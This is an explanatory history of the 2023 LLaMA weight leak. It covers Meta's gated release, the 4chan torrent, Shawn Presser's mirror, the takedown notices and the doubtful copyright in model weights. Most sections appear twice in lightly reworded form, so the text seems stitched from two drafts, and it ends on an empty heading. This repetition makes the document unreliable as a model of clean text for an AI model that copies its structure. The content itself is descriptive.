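# The 2023 LLaMA weight leak and its consequences

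## LLaMA, its restricted release and the leak (February to March 2023)

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 24 February 2023. A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Researchers could apply for the model files, and Meta sent them to approved applicants under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Meta did not offer a public chatbot running on LLaMA or sell access to it. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and from then on anyone could download them.

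Vice called this the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta spent part of March asking websites to take copies down, with little success, and in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak also intensified an existing debate, which Guzman (2023) summarised that week in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*. Some researchers wanted outsiders to have AI models so that more people could look for faults in them. Others thought that this would mostly help people with bad intentions.

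### Weights, base models and ways of releasing them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold everything the model has learned. The weights start out random. The training program goes through text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Each weight is one parameter, so a "7B" model has seven billion of them.

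Finding good values for those numbers accounts for almost all the expense. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, reports that the final training run of the largest one took about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of the time. That is roughly a million chip-hours, or about $2 million at that spring's rental price of $2 an hour per A100. The whole project used the chips for about five months, which would cost around $15 million at the same price. Copying the trained model takes an afternoon. Anyone with a copy can run the model to produce text, which is called inference, or train it further. The developer cannot see what they do with it or switch it off.

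LLaMA was a base model, trained by Meta only to continue text. This often confused people who were used to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched three months earlier. A base model given the question "What is the theory of relativity?" may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher (shawwn on GitHub), advised treating it as autocomplete by typing "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and letting the model finish the sentence.

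Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. This costs much less than the original training. In one brief experiment, Touvron and colleagues did a small amount of fine-tuning on written instructions, which raised the largest LLaMA's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 63.4% to 68.9%. Developers use the same technique to teach a model to turn down harmful requests. The LLaMA models that Meta distributed had no such training, so anyone who obtained them did not have to remove it. Meta's researchers tested the models for toxic and biased output, found that toxicity rose with model size, and wrote that their tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

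Companies differed in how much access they gave to their models. OpenAI kept the weights of its 2020 model, GPT-3, on its own servers, where customers sent text in and got text back. This lets the company log requests, block a customer or change the model overnight. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has published the training data. Meta chose a gated release for LLaMA, in which the developer gives the weights only to applicants it has approved. An approved applicant gets the same file that an open release would have provided, so once it is downloaded, the developer's only safeguard is the licence and the applicant's willingness to keep to it.

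### What made LLaMA worth copying

The four models have 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters. Meta called them 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B, though the third is also called 30B, the label on the download. They use the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with a few improvements that other laboratories had already published. Meta departed from usual practice by training small models for a very long time.

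In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to spend a fixed budget of training compute, and found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Their rule gives a 10-billion-parameter model about 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. But the rule counts only the compute used in training. Running a model also takes compute, and a larger model needs more of it. A small model with extra training may therefore use more compute in training than a larger one of the same quality, but less over its lifetime. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7B model kept improving even after a trillion tokens. They trained the two smaller models on one trillion tokens each and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The 7B model therefore saw about 150 tokens per parameter, while the 65B model saw about 21, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues would have prescribed.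 The extra training went mostly to the small models, which a person without a data centre might hope to run.

The headline result was that LLaMA-13B did better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most tests. The paper's scores support this, though some margins were thin. On the seven common-sense tests with scores for both models, LLaMA-13B scored higher on five and lower on two. It scored 79.2 to GPT-3's 78.9 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to a short scene, and 80.1 to GPT-3's 81.0 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. It also scored higher on school reading-comprehension exams and on MMLU. But the GPT-3 figures date from 2020, and OpenAI had improved its models a good deal since then. Touvron and colleagues cited an MMLU score of 77.4 for one of the newer ones, well above that of any LLaMA model. Meta had produced a model comparable to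 the GPT-3 of three years earlier at less than a tenth of the size, and a 65B model that was somewhat better.

The more important comparison for the history of the leak is with models that people could already download. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had released GPT-J with six billion parameters in 2021 and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion in 2022. Meta had released the OPT family in 2022 but restricted the largest model, OPT-175B, to approved applicants. BLOOM, from an international collaboration of researchers, had about 175 billion parameters and was open to all. The MMLU scores below come from Touvron and colleagues. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

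| Model | Parameters | Access to the weights, February 2023 | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 30B | open | 26.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20B | open | 33.6 |
| LLaMA | 7B | on application | 35.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | none | 43.9 |
| LLaMA | 13B | on application | 46.9 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (fine-tuned) | 11B | open | 55.1 |
| LLaMA | 33B | on application | 57.8 |
| LLaMA | 65B | on application | 63.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | none | 67.5 |
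| PaLM | 540B | none | 69.3 |

The smallest LLaMA scored slightly higher than GPT-NeoX with a third of the parameters, and OPT-30B did little better than chance. Google's Flan-T5-XXL, which anyone could download, beat LLaMA-13B on this exam. But Google had fine-tuned it on many tasks with short answers, which gave it an advantage on a short-answer exam. It was much less useful for writing a page of prose or keeping up a conversation, which is what most of the people downloading LLaMA wanted.

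Presser told a reporter that the largest public language model before LLaMA had 20 billion parameters. He overlooked BLOOM and the bigger OPT models, an understandable mistake because hardly any hobbyist could run them. Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 175 billion parameters fills 350 gigabytes of memory and needs at least five 80-gigabyte cards, Nvidia's largest. LLaMA-13B fills 26 gigabytes, and Touvron and colleagues ran it on a single card. In February 2023, the existing open models were therefore either small and weak or too big for nearly everyone to run. LLaMA was the first family of general base models to perform well at sizes one person could run. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2023) described it as newer and more advanced than OPT-175B but did not mention that it was far smaller.

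### Why Meta restricted access

Meta had recently made two other language models public, and both releases had gone badly. In August 2022 it released a chatbot, BlenderBot, which told users that Donald Trump was still president and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "creepy". In November its research division released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, with a public demonstration and downloadable weights. Scientists soon got it to produce confident nonsense with invented references, including a text on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demonstration down after three days. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up but was received with great enthusiasm.

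The people who had built Galactica took this hard. Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that when someone asked Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, why LLaMA was not open to everyone, he answered that last time "people threw vitriol at our face". Joelle Pineau, who ran the research division, put it more mildly. She told VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect of Galactica, that today she would "manage the release", and that the next generation of models had benefited from the experience.

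Meta's staff fought over whether to release the model openly, according to *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023), which relied largely on anonymous sources. LeCun's researchers in Paris had a model nearly ready, called Genesis, and wanted to give it away. LeCun had long argued that outside developers would improve an open model faster than Meta could alone, and Meta badly needed to catch up with OpenAI. When the researchers asked for permission, the legal and policy teams objected. They reminded Zuckerberg of the years of hearings and bad press over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook after the 2016 election, and argued that Meta would take the blame if criminals used the model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open release could draw the attention of regulators already pursuing the company. *Why Meta opened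 up* (GZERO Media) summarizes the lawyers' case similarly.

At a meeting in late January 2023 Zuckerberg told his executives that he wanted to move fast. Genesis became LLaMA, which Meta released a month later with restricted access. The restrictions look like a compromise between the researchers and the lawyers, though that is an inference from the order of events. LeCun's public explanation mentioned only the reaction to Galactica, while Meta (2023) wrote in its announcement that it had chosen a noncommercial research licence and case-by-case approval "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". These reasons are compatible, but they call for different kinds of restriction. An application form is quite a good way to avoid another humiliating public demonstration, since it keeps casual users and journalists away. It is a weak way to keep the weights from criminals, because a single careless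 or defiant recipient can let them out.

Meta offered access to academics, industrial research laboratories, and people at government and civil-society organisations. Applicants filled in a form linked from the paper. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, they gave an email address, and Meta vetted each person before allowing the download. Those who passed each got their own download link. The New York Times reported that 4,000 outside researchers received the model and that Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests. If no later applicants got through, Meta approved about one in 25. The screening kept most applicants out, but within days of the announcement there were still thousands of complete copies on machines that Meta did not control.

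The code for running LLaMA was public on the code-hosting site GitHub from the first day, but Meta restricted access to the weights, without which the code does nothing. Press reports from the time often blurred this distinction by saying that Meta had released LLaMA's "code". Meta added to the confusion by presenting the release as part of its commitment to open science, and many readers came away thinking that LLaMA was open source and that the application form was a formality.

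### The leak, step by step

The files appeared on 4chan's technology board, in a long-running thread about chatbots. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) credits a user named "llamanon", who posted on a Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. Vincent's report for The Verge, *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), dates the posting to 3 March. Time zones do not easily explain the difference, because Thursday evening in India is still Thursday in Europe and America. Tech Newsday also mentions only the 7B and 65B models, whereas the files that circulated by the weekend included all four models. There may have been two postings a day apart.

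Llamanon posted a torrent, which splits files into small pieces that each downloader also passes on to others. Supply therefore grows with demand, and unlike an ordinary download, a torrent has no central server to shut down. The link contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files. Each downloader's software checks the pieces it receives against the hash and discards any that don't match.

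At about the same time, someone submitted a pull request, a publicly visible proposal to change a project's files, on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA. They proposed adding the torrent link to the official instructions, explaining that a torrent would save Meta bandwidth. Meta did not accept the request, but while it was pending, visitors to the page could use it to find the leaked files.

Presser heard about the torrent and started a download that was going to take more than 16 hours. He got impatient and looked through the files that had already arrived. One was the kind of download script that Meta gave to approved researchers. It still contained the leaker's personal link, and the link still worked, so Presser could download LLaMA directly from Meta's servers instead of from other torrent users. He remembered the speed as 220 megabytes a second. He published the method over the weekend of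 4 and 5 March in a GitHub repository named llama-dl. Meta closed the link about two hours later.

According to Presser, this happened at around two in the morning, during a party. He went down to the basement and copied everything to R2, a storage service from the internet company Cloudflare. R2 doesn't charge for outgoing data. Most cloud providers do, and at the common rate in those years of about nine cents per gigabyte, each download of the full set of files would have cost around $21, or about $21,000 for a thousand downloads. About 90 minutes after he began, Presser had a working mirror and had changed his script to point to it. His announcement on Twitter drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people got the model that way, though nobody has a proper count.

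The LLaMA files were already available by torrent when Presser put up his mirror. He argued in his notes that the torrent "isn't going anywhere", so determined people would get the files with or without him. His own download took 98 minutes, against about six hours by torrent, so the mirror saved an expert about four hours. It probably made a bigger difference to people who had never used a torrent, or whose employer blocked them, because they could now paste one line into a terminal instead.

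Presser also published the exact size of the download, 235,164,838,073 bytes. At two bytes per parameter, the precision at which developers normally store these models, it would hold 117.6 billion parameters. The four model sizes that Touvron and colleagues list in the paper add up to 117.4 billion, and rounding in their figures is enough to explain the difference. The leaked package was therefore the right size for all four complete models.

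Two comparisons gave better evidence than their size that the leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer with access to the official release, compared it with the leaked version for The Verge and found that they matched. Presser made the second comparison unintentionally, while trying to save time. When he pointed his torrent program at the copy he had downloaded from Meta's server, the program accepted every file as identical and immediately began sharing them. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about whether the leak was real or where it came from. In its public statement, which Pineau also gave, the company went no further than saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

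Meta could probably have identified the leaker. It generated a separate link for each approved person, and the leaker had left one in the torrent, so Meta could look it up in its records. Presser said he would be shocked if it had not done so. He doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee and thought an approved researcher was more likely, which fits with the torrent containing a personal link. Meta has never publicly named anyone. Personal links help trace a leak and may deter some people from leaking, but they do not help recover the files.

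For a few days, many people who tried the leaked model thought it was poor, partly because of its settings. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and separate code called the sampler picks one. The temperature setting controls how often the sampler picks unlikely tokens. Presser found that Meta's sample code set the temperature too high for his taste and had no penalty for repetition, so the model kept returning to the same subject. He changed the sampler and published his version on 7 March, less than a week after the leak. He announced that LLaMA was "something incredible", close to the best version of GPT-3. Earlier that week he had written that it was probably not up to OpenAI's standard, because the 30B model did not seem able to identify Captain Picard. He based neither opinion on measurements.

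### Takedowns and the question of copyright

Meta began asking for removals around 6 March. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, published a staff notice about one user's LLaMA repository. The notice relayed Meta's complaint that the upload was "a copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use". Delangue warned other users not to upload the weights. Vice reported that the notice came from GitHub, but the repository may well have been on Hugging Face, since Delangue ran that site.

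Meta's lawyers took a larger action two weeks later, on 20 March, when they sent GitHub the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), aimed at llama-dl. GitHub users can copy one another's repositories, and these copies, called forks, form a network around the original. Meta alleged that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original did, and GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. Presser had predicted in his notes that Meta would not risk its reputation among researchers by pursuing people who merely tried the model. He had also predicted, wrongly, that its lawyers would act only if somebody started charging for it.

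His repository held only some instructions and a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Meta's lawyers seem to have had this in mind, because they accused the site of "hosting and/or facilitating" the download. Removing 403 copies of the script made the weights harder to find on GitHub but did not affect the torrent.

Meta's licence for LLaMA was a contract, so it bound only the people who had agreed to it. The leaker presumably had, but strangers who downloaded the weights from a torrent had not. To act against them, Meta needed a right enforceable against everyone. Trade secret protection was unlikely to help once the files had spread across the internet. That left copyright, and it was uncertain whether Meta owned one in the weights at all.

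American law protects original works by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that hard work and expense do not earn a copyright if the result shows no creativity. Weights look similar to the directory, because no person writes them or chooses any of their billions of values; an optimisation program computes them from the data. Some GitHub users wanted to challenge the takedown on roughly this basis, arguing that nobody can hold copyright in a network trained on public data. Meta could reply that its researchers made many choices, such as which texts to include, in what proportions, and what architecture to train. It could also point to compiled software, which copyright protects even though a machine produces it. I think a court would find this comparison weaker than it looks, because a compiler translates text that a human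 wrote, and weights have no human-written original.

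## LLaMA, its restricted release and the leak (February to March 2023)

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models, which are programs that predict the words likely to come next in a text. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced it on 24 February 2023. Meta did not run a public chatbot on LLaMA or sell access to it. Researchers could apply for the model files, and Meta sent them to approved applicants under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could then download them.

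Vice, in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, called the leak the first of its kind from a major technology company. In March, Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little success, and in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak also intensified an existing debate, which Guzman (2023) summarised the week of the leak in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*. Some researchers wanted outsiders to have AI models so that more people could look for flaws in them, while others thought this would mostly help people with bad intentions.

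### Weights, base models and ways of releasing them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold everything the model has learned. The weights start out random. The training program goes through text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Each weight is one parameter, so a "7B" model has seven billion of them.

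Almost all the expense of building a model lies in finding good values for its weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the models, estimated that the final training run of the largest one took about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of the time. That is roughly a million chip-hours, or about $2 million at that spring's rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The whole project used the chips for about five months, which comes to around $15 million at the same price. Copying the finished weights takes an afternoon. Anyone with a copy can run the model to produce text, which is called inference, or train it further. The developer can neither see what they do with it nor switch it off.

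LLaMA was a base model, meaning Meta had trained it only to continue text. This often confused people used to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched three months earlier. If asked what the theory of relativity is, a base model may well reply with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher (shawwn on GitHub) who helped spread the leaked files, advised users to think of the model as autocomplete, typing "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and letting it finish the sentence.

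Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. This costs far less than the original training. In one brief experiment, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on a small number of written instructions, which raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 63.4% to 68.9%. Developers use the same technique to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The LLaMA that Meta distributed had no such training, so anyone who obtained it had no refusals to remove. Meta's researchers did test the models for toxic and biased output, found that toxicity tended to rise with model size, and wrote that their tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

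Companies differed in how much access they gave to their models. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 model, on its own servers, where customers sent text in and got text back. This lets the company log requests, block a customer or change the model at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer has published the training data. Meta chose a gated release for LLaMA, in which the developer gives the weights only to applicants it has approved. An approved applicant receives the same file that an open release would have provided, so after the download the developer can rely only on the licence and the applicant's willingness to keep to it.

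### What made LLaMA worth copying

The four models have 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters. Meta called them 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B, though the third is also known as 30B, the label on the download. They use the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with a few improvements that other laboratories had already published. Meta differed from those laboratories by training small models for a very long time.

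In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to spend a fixed budget of training compute, and found that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. By their rule, a 10-billion-parameter model should get about 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Touvron and colleagues reasoned that this rule ignores the compute needed to run a model, which grows with its size. A small model with extra training may take more compute to train than a larger one of the same quality, but less over its lifetime. They found that their 7B model kept improving even after a trillion tokens. They trained the two smaller models on one trillion tokens each and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The 7B model therefore saw about 150 tokens per parameter, while the 65B model saw about 21, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues would have prescribed. The small models were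 thus trained furthest beyond the rule, and they were the ones that a person without a data centre might hope to run.

The main result was that LLaMA-13B did better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most tests, though some of the margins were thin. On the seven common-sense tests where the paper gives scores for both, LLaMA-13B won five and lost two. It won by 79.2 to 78.9 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending to a short scene, and lost by 80.1 to 81.0 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. It also scored higher on school reading-comprehension exams and on MMLU. But the GPT-3 figures date from 2020, and OpenAI had improved its models a good deal since then. Touvron and colleagues themselves cited an MMLU score of 77.4 for one of the newer models, well above that of any LLaMA model. Meta had produced a model comparable to the 2020 GPT-3 at less than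 a tenth of the size, plus two larger models that were clearly better.

For the history of the leak, the more important comparison is with models that people could already download. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had released GPT-J, with six billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in 2022. Meta had released the OPT family in 2022 but limited the largest model, OPT-175B, to approved applicants. BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, had about 175 billion parameters and was open to all. The MMLU scores below come from Touvron and colleagues. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

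| Model | Parameters | Access to the weights, February 2023 | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 30B | open | 26.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20B | open | 33.6 |
| LLaMA | 7B | on application | 35.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | none | 43.9 |
| LLaMA | 13B | on application | 46.9 |
| Flan-T5-XXL (fine-tuned) | 11B | open | 55.1 |
| LLaMA | 33B | on application | 57.8 |
| LLaMA | 65B | on application | 63.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | none | 67.5 |
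| PaLM | 540B | none | 69.3 |

The smallest LLaMA scored slightly higher than GPT-NeoX, which had three times as many parameters, and OPT-30B did little better than chance. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model that anyone could download, beat LLaMA-13B on this exam. But Google had fine-tuned it on many tasks with short answers, so a short-answer exam overstated its general ability. It was much less useful for writing a page of prose or keeping up a conversation.

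Presser told a reporter that the largest public language model before LLaMA had 20 billion parameters. That overlooks BLOOM and the bigger OPT models, an understandable mistake because hardly any hobbyist could run them. Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a model of 175 billion parameters fills 350 gigabytes of memory and needs at least five of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte cards. LLaMA-13B fills 26 gigabytes, and Touvron and colleagues ran it on a single card. In February 2023, the available open base models were either small and weak or too big for nearly everyone to run, while LLaMA was good at sizes that one person could handle. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2023) described LLaMA as newer and more advanced than OPT-175B, but its smaller size mattered at least as much to the people who would soon download it.

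### Why Meta restricted access

Meta's attempts at openness shortly before LLaMA had gone badly. BlenderBot, a chatbot it released in August 2022, told users that Donald Trump was still president and described Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as "creepy" (New York Times, 2023, *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever*). In November 2022 Meta's research division released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, with a public demonstration and open weights. Scientists soon got it to produce confident nonsense with invented references, including a text on the benefits of eating crushed glass (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). Meta took the demonstration down after three days. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was received with great enthusiasm although it also made things up.

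The researchers took this hard. When someone asked Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, why LLaMA was not open to everyone, he answered that last time "people threw vitriol at our face". Joelle Pineau, who ran the research division, responded more mildly. She told VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations around Galactica, that today she would "manage the release", and that the next generation of models had benefited from the experience.

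Meta employees also fought over whether to release the model openly, according to a New York Times account based largely on anonymous sources. LeCun's researchers in Paris had a model nearly ready, called Genesis, and wanted to give it away. LeCun had long argued that outside developers would improve an open model faster than Meta could alone, and Meta badly needed to catch up with OpenAI. When the researchers asked for permission, the legal and policy teams objected. They reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms and the scrutiny that followed the 2016 election, and argued that Meta would be blamed if people with bad intentions used the model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open release could draw the attention of regulators who were already pursuing the company. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* summarizes the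 lawyers' case similarly.

In late January 2023 Zuckerberg told his executives that he had decided to reorganise parts of the company around AI, and he wanted to release something quickly. Genesis became LLaMA, which was released a month later with restricted access. The restriction looks like a compromise between the researchers and the lawyers, though this is inferred from the order of events. LeCun's public explanation mentioned only the reaction to Galactica. Meta (2023) gave a different reason in its announcement, writing that it had chosen a noncommercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

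These reasons are compatible, but they call for different kinds of access control. An application form works quite well if a company mainly fears another humiliating public demonstration, because it keeps casual users away. It is a weak way to keep the weights from criminals, because a single careless or defiant recipient can leak them.

Meta offered access to academics, people at government and civil-society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Applicants followed a link in the paper. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, they gave an email address, and Meta vetted each person before allowing the download. Approved applicants received individual download links. The New York Times reported that 4,000 outside researchers received the model and that Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests. If no later applicants got through, Meta approved at most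 one in 25. Although the screening was strict, the release still put thousands of complete copies on machines that Meta did not control.

The code for running LLaMA was public from the first day on GitHub, the main website where programmers publish their work, but Meta held back the weights, without which the code does nothing. Press reports from the time often blurred this distinction by saying that Meta had released LLaMA's "code". Meta added to the confusion by writing that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA as part of its commitment to open science, and Presser, for one, thought Meta was advertising the model as open source.

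### The leak, step by step

The files appeared on 4chan's technology board, in a long discussion thread about chatbots. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) credits a user named "llamanon", who posted on a Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. Vincent's report for The Verge, *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), dates the posting to 3 March. Time zones do not easily explain the difference, because a Thursday evening in India is still Thursday in Europe and America. Tech Newsday also mentions only the 7B and 65B models, whereas the files circulating by the weekend included all four. There may have been two postings a day apart.

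Llamanon posted a torrent. In an ordinary download, one server sends the file to everyone. A torrent splits the file into small pieces, and each person who downloads them also passes them on to others, so capacity grows with demand and there is no central server to shut down. The link contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files. Each participant's program checks the pieces it receives against the hash and discards any that do not match.

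At about the same time, someone submitted a pull request, a publicly visible proposal to change a project's files, to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA. The proposer wanted to add the torrent link to the official instructions, explaining that a torrent would save Meta bandwidth. Meta did not accept the change, but while the request was posted, visitors to the page could find the leaked files through it.

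Presser started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. He got impatient and looked through the files that had already arrived. One was a download script containing the leaker's personal link from Meta, which still worked and let Presser download LLaMA directly from Meta's servers. He remembered the speed as 220 megabytes a second, but his log of a full download works out at 40. He published the method on GitHub over the weekend of 4 and 5 March, in a repository called llama-dl. Meta closed the link about two hours later.

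By Presser's account, this happened at around two in the morning, during a party, and he ran down to the basement to copy everything to R2, a storage service from the internet company Cloudflare. R2 charges nothing for outgoing data, while most cloud providers charge for each gigabyte, commonly about nine cents in those years. At that price, the full set of files would have cost around $21 per download, or $21,000 for a thousand downloads. Within 90 minutes Presser had a working mirror and had changed his script to point to it. His announcement on Twitter drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people got the model that way, though nobody has a proper count.

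The torrent was already available, and Presser argued in his notes that it "isn't going anywhere" and that determined people would get the files with or without his mirror. His script downloaded them in 98 minutes, compared with about six hours by torrent. The mirror probably made less difference to experts than to people who had never used a torrent and now only had to paste one line into a terminal.

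Presser also published the exact size of the download, 235,164,838,073 bytes. At two bytes per parameter, the precision at which developers normally store these models, that is enough for 117.6 billion parameters. The four model sizes that Touvron and colleagues list in their paper add up to 117.4 billion, and rounding in their figures is enough to explain the gap. The download was therefore the right size for all four complete models.

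Two comparisons with Meta's official files gave better evidence than size that the leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the official one and told The Verge that they matched. Presser, who was only trying to save time, pointed his torrent program at the copy he had downloaded from Meta's server. The program accepted the files as identical to the leaked ones and began sharing them at once. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about whether the leak was real or where it came from. It said publicly only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

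Meta could probably have identified the leaker. If it generated a separate link for each approved person, as Presser believed, it could check its records for the link included in the torrent. He said he would be shocked if it had not done so. He doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee and thought an approved applicant was more likely, which is consistent with the presence of the link. Meta does not appear to have named anyone publicly. Personal links can help trace a leak and may deter some people from leaking, but they cannot recover the files.

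For a few days, many people who tried the leaked model thought it was poor, partly because of its settings. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and separate code, the sampler, picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks unlikely tokens. Presser found that Meta's sample code set the temperature too high and had no penalty for repetition, so the model kept returning to one subject. He changed the sampler, shared his version by 7 March, and declared LLaMA "something incredible", very close to GPT-3. A few days earlier he had written that it probably was not up to OpenAI's standard, since the 30B model did not seem to know who Captain Picard was. He based neither opinion on measurements. Outsiders had taken less than a week to find and fix a weakness that affected the model's reputation.

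### Takedowns and the question of copyright

Meta began asking for removals around 6 March, the start of the following week. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, published a staff notice about one user's LLaMA repository. The notice relayed a complaint from Meta, which called the upload "a copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use". Delangue warned other users not to upload the weights. Vice reported that the notice came from GitHub, but the repository may well have been on Hugging Face, since Delangue ran that site.

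Two weeks later, Meta took larger action against llama-dl. Its representatives sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March. GitHub users can copy one another's repositories, and these copies, called forks, form a network around the original. Meta alleged that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original did, and GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. Presser had charged nothing for the model. He had predicted in his notes that Meta's lawyers would act if somebody started charging for it, but that Meta would not risk its reputation by pursuing people who merely tried it.

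However, his repository held only instructions and a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere. Meta's complaint was broad enough to cover this, because it accused the site of "hosting and/or facilitating" the download. Removing 403 copies of the script made the files harder to find on GitHub but did not affect the torrent.

Meta's licence was a contract, so it bound only the people who agreed to it. The leaker had presumably agreed, but a stranger who downloaded the files from a torrent had not. To act against strangers, Meta needed a right that holds against everyone. Trade secret protection was unlikely to work once the files were all over the internet. That left copyright, but it was uncertain whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights at all.

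US copyright law protects original works by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that hard work and expense do not earn a copyright if the result shows no creativity. Model weights seem to have the same problem as the directory, because an optimisation program computes their billions of values from data and no person writes or chooses any of them. At least one GitHub user began preparing a formal challenge to the takedown on roughly this basis, arguing that nobody can hold copyright in a network trained on public data.

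Meta could reply that its researchers made many choices, such as which texts to include, in what proportions, and what architecture to train. It could also point to compiled software, which copyright protects even though a machine produces it. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a compiler translates text that a human wrote, and weights are not a translation of any such text. The training data made Meta's stance even more awkward. Touvron and colleagues had included Books3, a large collection of books, many of them in copyright. Presser had compiled Books3.

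No court appears to have ruled on Meta's claim, but the takedowns did not require a ruling. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American website escapes liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes material that a rights holder complains about, and it does not have to decide whether the complaint is valid. If a user objects, the site restores the material unless the complainant goes to court within about two weeks. Few people will risk a legal dispute with a company of Meta's size over a free download. A notice can therefore get files removed from a large, law-abiding host even when the copyright behind it is doubtful.

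It has no such effect on a torrent, where the hosts are thousands of private computers in many countries. Meta would have had to find every one of them, and any it missed could supply the files to the others again. The letter to GitHub also came late, 17 days after The Verge's date for the leak, and by then anybody who badly wanted the files had them. Copies of Presser's script also survived on privately run servers outside GitHub, and at least one was still online a year later. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later said the attempt to keep LLaMA behind closed doors "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

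Meta did not withdraw the model or close applications in response. It told Vice that its release strategy still struck the right balance between responsibility and openness. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, who had spent years giving models away, told The Verge that companies would find it harder to share anything if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology under conditions. She also doubted that many of the downloaders could do much with the model yet, since most people did not own hardware that could run the 65B version. That version needed 130 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

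## Running language models on home computers (from March 2023)

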